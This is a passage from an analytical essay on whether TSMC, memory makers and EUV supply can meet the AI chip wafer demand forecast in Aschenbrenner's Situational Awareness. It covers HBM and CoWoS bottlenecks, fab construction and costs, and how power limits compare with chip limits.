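Memory makers now have a strong incentive to expand. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines. But clean rooms take years to build. Epoch AI expects memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply to fall well short of demand for the foreseeable future, and Kwak Noh-jung, who runs SK Hynix, thinks the shortage could last until 2030.

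Aschenbrenner's word "easy" therefore describes packaging much better than memory. HBM sales nearly doubled in 2025, from $18 billion to $35 billion, but AI companies met part of their growing needs by taking a larger share of the market. That share is now 97%, which leaves almost no room to grow.

### How the shortages affect wafer demand

A logic die is useless without memory and a package, so designers have little reason to order more logic wafers than they can turn into finished chips. For example, the cut to Google's forecast removed a million chips. At about 14 finished TPU v7s per N3 wafer, that means about 71,000 fewer logic wafers, or 2.4% of the 2024 wafer base excluding 7 nm. AI's small share of logic wafers in 2025 is therefore a poor measure of how many AI chips buyers wanted.

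CoWoS capacity is also a rough check on the estimate that AI chips used 37–50% of that base in 2026. In 2025 the four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers and 560,000 CoWoS wafers, or 0.7 logic wafers per CoWoS wafer. The ratio for the TPU v7 is closer to 1.2, if its package is about as large as Blackwell's.

If TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose steadily from 70,000 to 130,000 wafers a month during 2026, it could process about 1.2 million wafers that year. Even if AI accelerators used all of that capacity, they would need only 840,000 to 1.4 million logic wafers, or 28–48% of the base. The top of the 37–50% estimate therefore looks hard to reach, although outside packaging companies add some capacity and the estimate includes networking chips and processors that may not need CoWoS.

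The later rows of the table look more achievable for packaging. At one logic wafer per CoWoS wafer, using 100% of the base in 2028 would require 250,000 CoWoS wafers a month, which is close to TSMC's reported plan. Using four times the base in 2030 would require a million a month, so capacity would have to grow by about 67% a year from the end of 2026. Based on the midpoints of the estimates above, capacity grew by about 87% in 2025 and is on course to grow by about 86% in 2026.

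Memory is the bigger obstacle. In 2025 the four designers bought about $79,000 of HBM for every logic wafer they used. At the same ratio and prices, the wafers in the 2028 row would need about $236 billion of HBM a year, nearly seven times the 2025 market, and those in the 2030 row about $945 billion. HBM production would have to grow by roughly 90% a year for five years. Designers could use less memory per wafer, but so far they have been adding more to each chip.

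If memory makers can't grow that fast, AI will use fewer wafers than Aschenbrenner forecast, even if buyers want as many as he expected. Unfilled orders are an obvious but unreliable measure of what buyers want. In November 2025 Wei said demand for TSMC's advanced processes was about three times what it could supply. Eight months later he said TSMC marks down its customers' forecasts because they add up to too much even if each customer is honest about its own needs.

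## The factories that 2030 demand would need and those being built

TSMC's plans would raise its leading-edge capacity, not counting 7 nm, to about three times the 2024 base by the end of 2028. Aschenbrenner forecast that AI alone would need four times that base in 2030. Factories take years to build, so TSMC would have to start building most of the additional ones needed by 2027 or 2028.

### How many gigafabs would AI need?

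In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner assumed that a gigafab, one of TSMC's very large factories, costs about $20 billion and makes 100,000 wafers a month. He thought TSMC would need "dozens" of them to make hundreds of millions of AI chips a year by 2030. Memory, packaging and networking could bring the total cost to over $1 trillion.

His own numbers imply fewer gigafabs. Four times the 2024 base is 1.0 million wafers a month excluding 7 nm, or 1.6 million including it, which would take 10 or 16 gigafabs respectively. Two dozen would make 2.4 million wafers a month, or a billion H100-equivalents a year at his figure of 35 H100s per wafer. That is well above the "many hundreds of millions" in his table.

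"Dozens" of factories is about right if each phase of a gigafab counts as one factory, which is how TSMC often counts them. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists four N3 phases at the Tainan site. If nearly all N3 wafers come from there, each phase made about 32,000 a month at the end of 2025. Producing four times the 2024 base would take 31 to 50 factories of that size.

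### What TSMC is building

TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Over the next few years it plans to build 13 in Taiwan, some for packaging, and five or six abroad. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC built or converted nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. The dates below come mainly from 张's transcript of TSMC's October call with analysts.

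| Site | Node | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, five phases | N2 | Late 2025 to late 2026 |
| Tainan | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | N3 | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second factory | N3 | 2028 |
| Taichung | A14 | Late 2028 at the earliest |
| Arizona, third and fourth factories | N2 and A16 | No firm date |

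TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, so the new N3 factories depart from past practice. In July it also pledged to invest another $100 billion in Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but gave no schedule and said the pace would depend on the market.

TSMC's capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, and its 2026 budget is $60–64 billion. About 70–80% of that budget is for advanced processes. Some of the increase comes from higher equipment prices, as C.C. Wei acknowledged in July. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, and UBS expects $90 billion.

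In October TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). Sales grew by 36% in 2025, so they would nearly double in two years instead of five. TSMC's revenue is therefore growing as fast as Aschenbrenner thought the company would have to expand, although some of the growth comes from higher prices.

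### Estimating capacity in 2028 and 2030

TSMC does not publish its wafer capacity, so the table below combines its stated growth rates with outside estimates. Tom's Hardware starts from reports that N3 reached about 60,000 wafers a month in its first year. TSMC expects 45% more from N2, which gives roughly 90,000 by the end of 2026. In April, TSMC forecast that N2 capacity would grow by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). Wei said in July that the rate was now higher, and in October that capacity would more than double in 2027. The upper N2 figures assume that capacity doubles in 2027 and then grows by 70%.

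Tom's Hardware puts growth for N5 and N3 together at 25% a year through 2027. At that rate, 250,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 would grow to 390,000 at the end of 2026, in line with the output that TSMC's recent revenue implies.

| End of year | N5 and N3, wafers a month | N2 and newer, wafers a month | Total | Multiple of 2024 base without 7 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 250,000 | 0 | 250,000 | 1.0 |
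| 2026 | 390,000 | 90,000 | 480,000 | 1.9 |
| 2027 | 490,000 | 150,000–180,000 | 640,000–670,000 | 2.6–2.7 |
| 2028 | 490,000 | 260,000–305,000 | 750,000–795,000 | 3.0–3.2 |
| 2030 | – | – | 1.0–1.2 million | 4.0–5.0 |

The 2028 row leaves N5 and N3 unchanged, though the two N3 factories due that year could eventually add about 60,000 wafers a month. The 2030 row is much less certain, because TSMC has given no capacity plan that far ahead. It is based on growth of 15–25% a year after 2028. The lower rate is TSMC's pace before the AI boom, and the higher rate is the revenue growth it forecast in January for 2024 to 2029.

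If TSMC had kept doubling every five years, its capacity in 2030 would be 2.3 times the 2024 base. On these estimates, it would pass that level in 2027. But this capacity serves all customers, and phones, PCs and other products still use about as many wafers as the whole 2024 base. Average capacity during 2030 would be 3.7 to 4.5 times the base, which leaves 2.7 to 3.5 times the base for AI. AI could get the full four times the base only if TSMC expanded faster or other customers gave up most of their wafers.

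The 18 or 19 factories TSMC has announced point to a similar shortfall. If a third are for packaging and the rest match the N3 phases in size, they would add about 400,000 wafers a month. Together with capacity at the end of 2026, that is 3.5 times the base for all customers.

### What the factories would cost

The best public guide to current factory prices is Wei's statement that the extra $100 billion for Arizona would probably buy four or more factories, including packaging plants. That is an average of at most $25 billion each. If each factory makes 32,000 wafers a month, 100,000 wafers of monthly capacity would cost up to $78 billion, about four times Aschenbrenner's figure.

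Most of TSMC's expansion is in Taiwan, where building is cheaper. Its capital spending for 2025 to 2027 should total about $178 billion, using analysts' average estimate for 2027. If three-quarters of that pays for the roughly 440,000 wafers a month of capacity that TSMC adds from 2026 to 2028, each 100,000 wafers a month costs about $30 billion. New factories cost more than this average because some of the added capacity comes from converting old lines. TSMC says N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than N3, and A14 will cost even more.

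| Price per 100,000 wafers a month | Cost of 1.0 million a month | Cost of 1.6 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (Aschenbrenner) | $200 billion | $320 billion |
| $30 billion (TSMC's recent spending) | $300 billion | $480 billion |
| $78 billion (Arizona, upper limit) | $780 billion | $1.25 trillion |

Aschenbrenner counted too many gigafabs but priced them too low, so his errors partly offset each other. Two dozen gigafabs at $20 billion each would cost $480 billion, which is within the range above. With memory and packaging added, his total of over $1 trillion is plausible.

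### Why supply lags behind demand

TSMC's capital spending fell just as the AI boom began. It averaged $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022, then dropped to about $30 billion in both 2023 and 2024, according to totals in the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A new factory takes two to three years to build, so those cautious budgets are still limiting supply. Wei said TSMC's 2026 spending will add almost no output that year and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap between supply and demand would narrow in 2028 and 2029.

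TSMC is cautious because it has to pay for a factory whether or not customers fill it. Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on this scale would be a "big disaster". He asked cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses and checked their finances. TSMC has since sent staff to check construction and power supply at American data centres, partly to make sure its chips do not end up in storage.

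TSMC is also getting more wafers out of its existing factories by converting N5 lines to N3, which reuses 85–90% of the equipment, and by shifting work among its N7, N5 and N3 lines. Demand is also rising. 郑 reports that Wei said in October that customers kept raising their forecasts, so he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow.

### How fast does TSMC expect AI to grow?

In January, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties each year from 2024 to 2029. That would be a nine- to tenfold increase, compared with 32-fold under Aschenbrenner's yearly doubling. AI used about 6% of the narrower wafer base in 2024. If revenue per wafer stayed the same, AI would use about 55–60% of that base in 2029 at TSMC's rate and 190% at Aschenbrenner's.

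TSMC's forecast already looks too low, since AI chips probably used 37–50% of the base in 2026, even if not all of them were accelerators. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC expects its accelerator wafer shipments to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year. In July, Wei said AI growth was "stronger" than the January forecast but declined to give a number because it kept increasing.

The compute forecast published with the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025 falls between the two. It assumes that AI chip production grows 1.65-fold a year and that each chip improves 1.35-fold a year, so the world's stock of AI computing reaches 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. The actual stock should exceed that, since Epoch AI's data imply more than 50 million by the end of 2026 and sales growing about 2.5-fold a year. But if production and wafer use both grew only 1.65-fold a year until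 2030, AI would need about 1.2 times the 2024 base, less than a third of Aschenbrenner's figure.

### Could lithography machines cap output?

Chipmakers print the finest patterns on a wafer with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines in volume, and they cost $300 million to $400 million each. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, argued in a March 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these machines will be the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. His calculation goes as follows:

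1. A gigawatt of data centres running Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 N3 wafers, 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
2. Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it manages about 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips therefore needs about 3.5 machines for a year.
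4. Chipmakers have 250 to 300 machines. ASML makes about 70 a year and may reach a little over 100 by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700, enough for 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

Those 200 gigawatts would take about 12.2 million N3 and N5 wafers a year, almost exactly four times the 2024 base. So Aschenbrenner's forecast just fits under Patel's ceiling, but only if every EUV machine in the world is used to make AI chips. If a quarter of the machines are used for phones, PCs and other products, AI's maximum drops to about three times the base.

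The ceiling could be higher. Patel left out improvements in the machines' speed, and ASML's newer models can do more than twice as much as its early ones. ASML may also build more machines. On TSMC's July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said ASML had just announced extra EUV capacity for 2028. Patel doubts that ASML can expand quickly, because it depends on thousands of suppliers and on small groups of specialists, such as those who make its mirrors at Zeiss. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its own expansion plans.

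Older factories are another way around the limit, since chipmakers can produce 7 nm chips without EUV. Patel thinks AI companies might use these chips if they are desperate enough for computing power. But each 7 nm chip does less work, so a model has to run across more of them, and moving data between chips takes time and energy.

### Samsung, Intel and Terafab

TSMC's rivals are too small to change the 2030 figures much. Together they have only about a tenth of the world's 3–5 nm capacity, so even tripling their 2024 capacity would add only about 0.2 times TSMC's 2024 base. Intel's Fab 52, which can make the company's newest chips, has an estimated capacity of 40,000 wafers a month, less than half of what TSMC should reach at N2 by the end of 2026.

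Switching foundries is also slow. Wei said in January that designers need two to three years to learn to use a new process fully, and another year or two to reach high volumes. A designer that starts now would get large numbers of chips between late 2029 and 2031. Wei has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but some are looking at other foundries anyway. Patel said Apple was talking to other suppliers because demand for AI chips was squeezing it out of TSMC.

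Terafab, the chip factory project started by Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, is much more ambitious. Musk wants it to make a million wafers a month, four times the narrower 2024 base. At 20 EUV passes per wafer, it would need about 400 EUV machines, or four years of ASML's production even at the rate Patel expects in 2030.

TSMC is now negotiating to use Terafab's capacity, on the condition that TSMC runs the factory. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that supply-chain sources saw TSMC asserting its bargaining power more openly on the October call. If the two sides agree, Terafab will give TSMC another site and another source of money, but the factory will still have to wait for the same machines.

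### Power or chips?

Aschenbrenner thought electricity would probably be the biggest constraint on AI, ahead of chips. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) likewise estimated that the power available in 2030 would support a training run only about a fifth as large as chip production would allow.

Power was a common complaint in 2024 and 2025, but by 2026 chips had become the tighter limit for many companies. Cloud companies told Wei that they had started planning their power five or six years earlier and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. Google has been buying land with power connections and paying deposits on gas turbines, but Patel says it has to fill many of its data centres with Nvidia's chips because it cannot get enough of its own.

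The difference in construction times helps explain the change. Patel says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Shifting wafers from phones and PCs to AI delayed a chip shortage, as Aschenbrenner expected, but Patel thinks there is little left to shift. Some in the industry still worry about power, and analysts asked TSMC in July and October whether a power shortage could leave chips unused.

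Newer chips also need less power per wafer than Aschenbrenner assumed. He allowed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, or 35 kilowatts for the chips from one wafer. Patel's figures for Rubin work out to about 16 kilowatts per wafer, even with cooling and networking included. The 12 million wafers in Aschenbrenner's 2030 forecast would therefore need about 200 gigawatts instead of 420. A single year's chips would still use about 40% of American electricity production, so power could become the tighter limit again if chip production ever grows that much.
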